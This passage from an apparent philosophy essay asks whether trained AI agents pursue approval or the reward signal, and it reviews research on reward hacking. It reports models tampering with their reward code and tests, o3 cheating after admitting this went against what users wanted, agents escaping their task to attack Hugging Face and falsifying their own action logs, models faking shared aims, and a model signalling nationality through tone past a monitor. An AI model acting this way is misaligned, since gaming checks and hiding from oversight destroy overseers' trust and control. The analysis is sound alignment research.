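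*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data released by Farquhar and colleagues. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheating.

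This camera is a monitor and doesn't carry the reward, unlike the one pointed at Cohen's magic box. The agent also can't alter the overseer's forecasts. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can stop an agent from learning to disable a monitor over several steps, but it doesn't test forged approval. The apple experiment let agents corrupt the approval signal itself.

MONA does not stop an agent from winning approval by bad means within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent still has an incentive to control the approval of its current action, though not of later ones. If Ruth's AI could deliver a translation and forge her message in one action, MONA would reward the forgery. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and using other methods to deal with cheating inside a step. Decoupled approval might be one such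 method, because the forged score would go to whichever action Ruth was judging at the time. It would not stop the AI from proposing a translation with a misleading note that persuaded her to approve it, and such a note wouldn't count as tampering.

The overseer also has to make her forecast without seeing the outcome. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries. The experimenters built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and its decisions followed the tone. It didn't learn this under MONA, but when the experimenters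 scored each summary by letting a fixed model decide from it and checking the result, the model again signalled nationality through tone.

A real overseer's forecasts would be less accurate than those in Camera Dropbox. Heath replaced them with predictions from simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating in advance. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These were small pilot runs, mostly one per setting, and the best used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

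### What decoupling changes

An agent that has learned not to tamper isn't necessarily seeking approval. In the apple experiment, the policy chose actions based on what the agent saw, and the training algorithm used the scores only to adjust the policy. Nothing in the method requires the policy to contain a state like S. The agent's behaviour fits an objective about apples at least as well as one about approval, because the scores rewarded collecting apples. Uesato and colleagues expect only that their agents won't try to corrupt the feedback, not that they will avoid corrupting it. The experiment doesn't test whether the agents would turn down approval they knew was forged.

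If we treat the training algorithm as part of the system, whatever registers a high score can play the role of S. Decoupling changes which action gets the credit, but a favourable judgment and moving a block both still raise the score. On Fodor's theory, only the causes of S matter, so decoupling gives us no new reason to say that S is about approval. Computing reward from the agent's beliefs was a more direct attempt to change what the objective is about.

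Decoupling matters more if an objective's content depends on what training selected. In honest training, approval and its signal explained the selected behaviour equally well. In the decoupled example they don't, because tampering raises the signal without making any behaviour more likely on average, and the differences between Ruth's scores explain which behaviour survives. This is a reason to say that the AI's objective, if it has one, is for approval, and it holds even if the engineers catch no cheats. But it applies only to the kind of corruption the guarantee covers. If no forgery in training favoured the action Ruth was judging, the history fits "approval, or a forgery that favours this action" just as well.

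### Would a second route change what S is about?

As we saw, Fodor's appeal to many sensory routes doesn't help much when each of two channels can cause S alone. With a majority vote, as in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, no single channel can cause S. Suppose Ruth reports each judgment by button, by telephone and in a written review, and S occurs only if at least two of the reports are favourable.

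If the intruder can corrupt only one route, he can't cause S unless Ruth has also approved by another. He then can't make S misrepresent her as approving, so the arrangement prevents misrepresentation without explaining how it could happen. If he can corrupt two routes, he can cause S whatever Ruth thinks, even if none of her own reports are getting through. His forgeries then depend on her approvals no more than they did with one channel. In both cases, S could also still be about "two favourable reports", just as the dog-symbol could be about the retinal pattern.

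A better arrangement would use one route to check another. Suppose only button messages cause S, but the AI telephones Ruth about every tenth translation and stops accepting button messages if two of the last ten calls contradict them. If the switch under the button wears out, Ruth's approvals no longer cause S, and the AI learns from its calls that she has approved translations for which no message arrived. After two such calls, it stops accepting button messages, so the intruder's forgeries no longer cause S either. If we block the forgeries instead, her approvals still cause S. Whether forgeries cause S therefore depends on whether approvals do, but not the reverse. This dependence comes from how the AI works, and we can describe it without mentioning what S means.

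The links don't break at the same time, which is a problem for Fodor because his fourth condition requires the dependence to hold at a given time. Up to 20 translations may pass between the switch wearing out and the second contradictory call, and forgeries still work during that period. Calling about every translation would shorten the delay. But if the AI waited for Ruth's answer before accepting each message, no forgery could cause S, and there would again be nothing to misrepresent.

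A defender could relax the condition to allow a short delay, arguing that the AI's readiness to stop trusting the button is a fact about its present state rather than its history. But a trained dog also gradually stops salivating at a bell if food no longer follows. So the relaxed condition might bring back the conclusion that salivation means food.

Even with the relaxed condition, the dependence holds only while the telephone is secure. An intruder who could imitate Ruth's voice could confirm his own forgeries, and those forgeries would keep working after the switch had worn out. The check also can't distinguish Ruth's judgment from what she says about it. If she told the AI she approved of a translation she privately thought was bad, the telephone check would confirm the button press.

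## Language models that alter their own grading

The simulated agents that threw blocks may have had no state like S, and nobody could ask them what their overseer wanted. Language models can answer that question, and researchers have recorded many cases in which they interfered with the programs that grade their work.

In most of these cases a program does the grading, and no person judges the individual answer. The signal is the score, and the nearest thing to approval is what the people who set the task would think of the work if they saw how the model did it. The comparison with Ruth's office depends on this looser sense of approval, since Ruth judges the translations herself.

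People use the term "reward hacking" for several kinds of behaviour. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a collection of 92,761 examples from eleven datasets. A sycophantic model agrees with the user whatever the facts are. This can win real approval, as when Ruth approves a smooth but bad translation. A model that games an evaluation passes an automatic check without doing the task, much like sending a forged message that fits the template. In reward tampering, the model changes the mechanism that computes the score.

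### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model that learned mild kinds of cheating would go on to serious ones. They trained it on a series of tasks where it could earn reward by matching a user's political views, then by flattering a user's work, then by altering a checklist so that an unfinished job looked finished. Finally, they gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which they had never trained it to change.

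The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A comparison model that hadn't been trained on the series of tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. When Denison and colleagues retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop.

None of the three readings predicts a tampering rate of about 1 in 730. The approval reading implies that a model that understood what it was doing would never tamper, while the signal reading implies that it would tamper nearly every time, since it had access to the code. The model may have rarely noticed the opportunity, or it may have had no single objective across all the trials.

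The retraining is more informative because it resembles the test of breaking one link to see whether another survives. Training the model to flatter less also made it tamper less, so the tampering depended partly on whatever the model had learned from the milder tasks. To find out whether the dependence was asymmetric, the experimenters would also have had to train away the tampering and see whether the flattery remained.

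MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training of its models, whereas Denison and colleagues built their tasks for the experiment. MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model general knowledge of how to cheat on such tasks, through documents or prompts, and then trained it by reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat. The model also began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage research code in about 12 per cent of the relevant trials.

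One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model went on cheating, but 75 to 90 per cent of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This is hard to explain on a simple signal reading, because the cheating earned the same score with or without permission, so a model that learned only to value the score should have learned the same thing in both cases. Instead, what the model learned depended on whether it took the cheating to be something people wanted. The result doesn't establish the approval reading either, because the model without permission learned to cheat just as readily. Once the model has permission, its cheating fits both readings, since a model that wanted approval would have no reason to refrain.

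### Saying no and doing it anyway

The best-known evidence about what models understand comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, which would put the rate there at about 30 per cent or more. On one of the research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also simply have been harder.

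After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tested different instructions before a research task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four other scenarios and found that o3 cheated most, often after being told not to.

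The answers show that o3 could represent the difference between a high score and what the user wanted. Other models can too. When Quan and colleagues asked six models to classify transcripts, the four strongest recognized reward tampering with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, though the weakest was only 58 per cent accurate. So we can't explain these cases as we explained Ruth's original AI, which couldn't tell a forged approval from a real one.

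But a model can represent a difference without caring about it. A smoker can correctly say that his doctor would disapprove of the next cigarette and still smoke it. If o3 had an objective in these runs, and if it understood while planning what it said when asked, then its objective was not the user's approval. Both conditions are open to doubt. METR asked its question after the model had written the plan, and a model may work out the answer only when somebody asks. METR also considers that a model might treat the tasks as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. On some tasks o3 reliably answered that its cheating did fit the user's intention, and in those runs it may have been wrong about what people approved of rather than indifferent to it.

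The answers also don't settle what S is about, because S and the objective can differ in content. A model could have an internal state about approval, know that its cheating would make that state false, and cheat anyway.

The signal reading has its own disjunction problem, separate from the one about approval. METR points out that the model receives no reward for its scores on these evaluations, and treats the cheating as something the model learned in training and carried over to tasks that resemble its training. If o3's objective is about the reward supplied in training, cheating on METR's tasks doesn't achieve it, because an evaluation score only resembles that reward. Even a model that pursued the signal could therefore misfire by mistaking a test for training. If the objective is instead about any high score, wherever it occurs, the cheating does achieve it.

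### An attack on a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that asked them to break into test programs and bring back a piece of data as proof. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

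Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Within hours, the group had a general way to produce the proof without doing any task. They held back from submitting it because a paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that the scorer would also examine how each agent obtained its proof. OpenAI had not included that check, so they would have passed. The agents spent days looking for ways to make a false success look real, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

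Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents, in their written reasoning, most often said they joined the attack to learn about the scorer. They recognized that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it.

The approval reading predicts this behaviour poorly. An agent that wanted its developers to judge its work favourably would gain nothing by fooling a scorer, since it would know that the developers had been misled or had made no judgment. The signal reading predicts the behaviour fairly well. So does the disjunctive reading, since honest work on an impossible task cannot succeed. Both readings also fit the change in the board's messages. In the early hours most were about finding valid solutions, although the agents were not supposed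 to be helping each other, and by the third day most were about fooling the scorer. Only a case like Ruth's lost message would distinguish the two readings, and the incident contained none.

Some of the behaviour doesn't fit an agent that pursues its own score. Several agents took risks that could ruin their own tasks so that others could learn something about the scorer. Many of them had already seen a proof obtained by cheating and thought this disqualified them, so they had little to lose, but they also had nothing to gain for themselves. METR describes a general inclination among the agents to help their "peers". Perhaps their objective was for agents like them to pass, or they had several objectives at once.

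At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in making some entries false, all in small tests that were easy to notice. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated reason was always to fool the automatic scorer, never people. Greenblatt adds that a search for agents trying to deceive humans found only rare cases. These findings fit an objective about the score better than a general aim of escaping human control.

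The investigators could not experiment on the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. Their agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read without help from other AI models, which were often unreliable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter objected that the team seemed unable to change the conditions and see what the agents did differently. Another blamed the benchmark, citing the report's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be exploited as intended. A simple and useful test would have been to tell some agents, truthfully, that no one would check their methods. If an agent had then submitted the false proof at once, that would have shown that only the expected check had held it back.

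### Could it be a habit?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) suggests that an AI that cheats may have no objective about reward at all. Turner argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it. He imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button when the AI puts rubbish in a bin. While the AI works, it is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens routines for recognizing rubbish and picking it up. This process doesn't require the AI to represent the reward, and even if the AI later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to want it pressed.

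On this view, a model cheats because training sometimes rewarded it for exploiting flawed tests, which strengthened the routines that do so. The model now uses those routines when it meets something similar. It has no state that represents reward, so tampering with the signal can't satisfy such a state or make it false, and the question of which of the three readings is correct doesn't arise.

Some of METR's observations support this. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from where it assumed they would be, although the task supplied none. METR counted these runs as cheating because the behaviour looked like something training had instilled. The agents in the 2026 incident worked hard to alter the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer that read everything would have seen it. An agent reasoning carefully about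 how to get a pass would have wanted to hide both. METR isn't sure why the agents treated the two differently. One of its suggestions is that OpenAI tries not to train on the written reasoning, so the models may have learned not to worry about scorers seeing it.

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody approved of, even when the approval is honest. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They then had another model, standing in for human judges, rank its answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers differed in little else, the judge ranked the one without the word higher 79 per cent of the time. But its rankings recorded only which answer was better, not why. A reward model trained on the rankings scored the answer containing "AI" higher in 77 per cent of similar pairs, and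 further training raised the share of answers with the word from 19 per cent to 100 per cent. The effect did not occur when Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without the word equally good.

Despite the paper's title, this isn't tampering in our sense, because every judgment was real and reached the training process intact. The trained model used the word "AI" constantly, but as far as anyone can tell, it had no objective about the word or about approval. According to the habit explanation, cheating may be similar, getting stronger because it occurs along with reward.

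The explanation is less convincing for the elaborate parts of the 2026 incident. The agents formed a false belief about how the scorer worked and organized days of research around it. If they had believed something else about the scorer, they would presumably have tried something else. A fixed routine for exploiting tests would not adjust in this way. A defender could say that training had strengthened a more general routine of finding out how the work will be graded and then doing whatever meets the standard. But on the action-based theory of desire, an agent wants a pass if it would use any means it believes will get it one. Calling so general a disposition a habit no longer distinguishes it from an objective about the signal.

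Cohen's argument about the camera and the box concerns an AI that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans accordingly, whereas Turner's example concerns one whose routines were shaped by reward. Language models now do a good deal of planning, so Turner's argument may apply less well as they improve. The dispute is partly about words, since Cohen treats a belief about where reward comes from as a goal. But it is also about whether anything inside the model registers reward and guides its choices, which is a factual question that can only be answered by examining the model's internals.

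### Evidence from activations

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Chalmers distinguishes a state's causes from its uses, and a similar distinction applies to the methods researchers use on activations.

Researchers train a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from a network's activations whether something is the case, which shows what information the activations carry. They also change the activations and observe how the output changes, to find out what the network uses them for. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations as if a black piece had become white, the network chose moves suited to a white piece. Either result alone would have been weaker, because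 activations can carry information that the network never uses.

We could train a probe to distinguish translations that Ruth had approved from those she hadn't. To rule out a state that registers only the signal, we would have to include forged and lost messages and see whether the probe's output followed the approvals or the messages. We could then switch the state on in a model whose overseer had approved nothing and see whether the model behaved as though its work was done. Chalmers warns that probes apply to belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals. A state that registered approval perfectly might still play no part in the model's goals.

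Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, show that a probe can detect a lot without revealing much about content. They took models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families and trained one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. Their classifiers learned to distinguish the two versions by their activations. They then tested the classifiers on versions trained on data with 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent hacking examples. On average, the score rose with the proportion of hacking examples, though for Qwen it levelled off.

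They also had another model judge whether each answer was a hack, and compared its judgments with the classifiers' results using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of hacks that were caught. For the versions trained on any hacking examples, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. That may be good enough for a useful alarm. But the classifiers learned to tell apart versions trained in two different ways, and those versions could differ in tone or length as well as in readiness to cheat.

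The hacking versions learned by imitating written examples, and nobody rewarded them for cheating at this stage. The pattern that the classifiers found is therefore poor evidence of a state that stands for a reward signal for cheating. Chalmers makes a similar observation about a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy" in one of Anthropic's models. The feature was active when the model flattered people, but a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering them.

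Changing activations gives better evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes precise what such experiments can establish. Suppose we think a network is carrying out a simple program, and we match each variable in the program to some part or pattern of the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always has the same result as making the matching change in the network. Changing the network therefore tests whether the program describes how the network works, and not only what it outputs.

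Geiger and colleagues then ask when part of a network represents something. They adopt three conditions from earlier work by Harding: the part carries information about the thing, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the thing. Their example is a network that judges whether two pictures show the same facial expression. It is nearly always right, but for one pair that doesn't match, it enters the state it normally enters for matching pairs. We would like to say that it has misrepresented this pair.

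Another program fits the network better. It is the same as the original except that it treats the awkward pair as a match. The network carries out this second program exactly, so by the strict standard it has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem in the language of computer science. For Ruth's AI, one program would set S when she approves, and a second would set S when she approves or somebody forges her message. Every change we made to the network would confirm the second program, because that program includes whatever the network does.

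Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons we might still prefer the program that the network follows imperfectly. It may be simpler, and so more useful for prediction, or the larger system may treat the exceptions as errors and tend to correct them. The appeal to simplicity is risky for Ruth's AI, because "S occurs when the number is 1" is simpler than either program. The appeal to correction is more promising and can be tested. If a model that discovered a false score went back and did the work properly without being asked, that would be a reason to treat the score's effect on it as an error by the model's own standard. Some models admitted to METR that their plans were not what the user wanted, but that admission alone is not such a reason.

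### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment applies Fodor's test to a language model by changing which messages affect the model. It uses a choice in which the model gives up little, so that the risk of being caught affects the result less.

A model translates documents for an overseer and may revise each draft as often as it likes. During initial honest training, the overseer's approval always comes with a message, and the model learns to stop revising when it has both. The experimenters then vary approval and the message separately, so that a trial can have both, only one, or neither. The model also sees a reliable record of the overseer's decisions, so it knows which messages are false and which approvals came without a message. The experimenters count how often it stops revising.

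| What the objective is about | Approval and message | Approval, message lost | No approval, false message | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Approval or tampering | Stops | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| The message | Stops | Continues | Stops | Continues |

This stage would show which facts the model acts on when it has all of them. It wouldn't show whether one link depends on another, since a model could respond to approval and to false messages for unrelated reasons.

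In the next stage, the experimenters train two copies of the model, one to go on revising after genuine approval and the other to go on revising after false messages. Each copy is shown only one kind of message in training, and the experimenters then test whether the other kind still makes it stop. The false messages come from a different address, which the model can see. If they were identical to real ones, as with the stolen key, training could not change the model's response to one kind without changing its response to the other. If the model from the first stage already goes on revising after messages that the record identifies as false, this stage has to use false messages that the record doesn't identify.

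| Copy trained to ignore approval: do false messages still work? | Copy trained to ignore false messages: does approval still work? | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Approval |
| Yes | Yes | Approval or tampering |
| Yes | No | The message |
| No | No | None, because each link fails with the other |

The top row shows the asymmetry that Fodor's theory requires. It would be the best evidence for the approval reading this experiment could produce, but it might also arise because the model had encountered far more genuine approvals than false messages, so that training on the approvals had wider effects. The experimenters should repeat the test after making the two equally familiar to the model. If both links survive, as in the second row, the model may have learned only a narrow rule about addresses, and the result would be better evidence about the training than about the model's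 earlier objective.

In the third row, approval works only as long as messages in general do, as we would expect if the model had been responding to the message all along. This result could also mean that false messages were so similar to genuine ones that the model learned to ignore both, while training on genuine approval taught it something about the record instead. The bottom row could also occur if either copy had simply learned never to stop. To check for this, the experimenters could include another reason to stop, such as a length limit, and see whether the copies still stop for it.

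We could also measure which of Boghossian's possible worlds is nearer by counting the training steps needed to reach a model that responds only to approval and one that responds only to false messages. This is a better measure than the number of settings an administrator has to change, because it concerns the model itself. It is still somewhat arbitrary, since a different training method might make the other world nearer.

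Retraining also takes time and produces a new model, whereas Fodor's fourth condition concerns what depends on what at a given moment. If researchers could find the activations through which genuine approval has its effect, they could block them during a single run and see whether false messages still worked. They would still have to choose where to break the link. Blocking the activations where the model reads the message would stop both genuine approval and false messages from having an effect, while blocking those where it reads the record might stop neither.

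Even after a clear result in the top row, the model's objective might still be about what is written in the record, because a language model learns of the overseer's judgment only through text. The experimenters could reduce this worry by letting the model learn of her judgment in ways it had never met in training, such as through a remark she makes to a colleague or her decision to send the translation to a client. A habit tied to the wording of a message or a record would probably not extend to these. If the model stopped revising when it overheard the remark, and started again when it learned that the remark was about another document, that would be some evidence that it was tracking what she thought.
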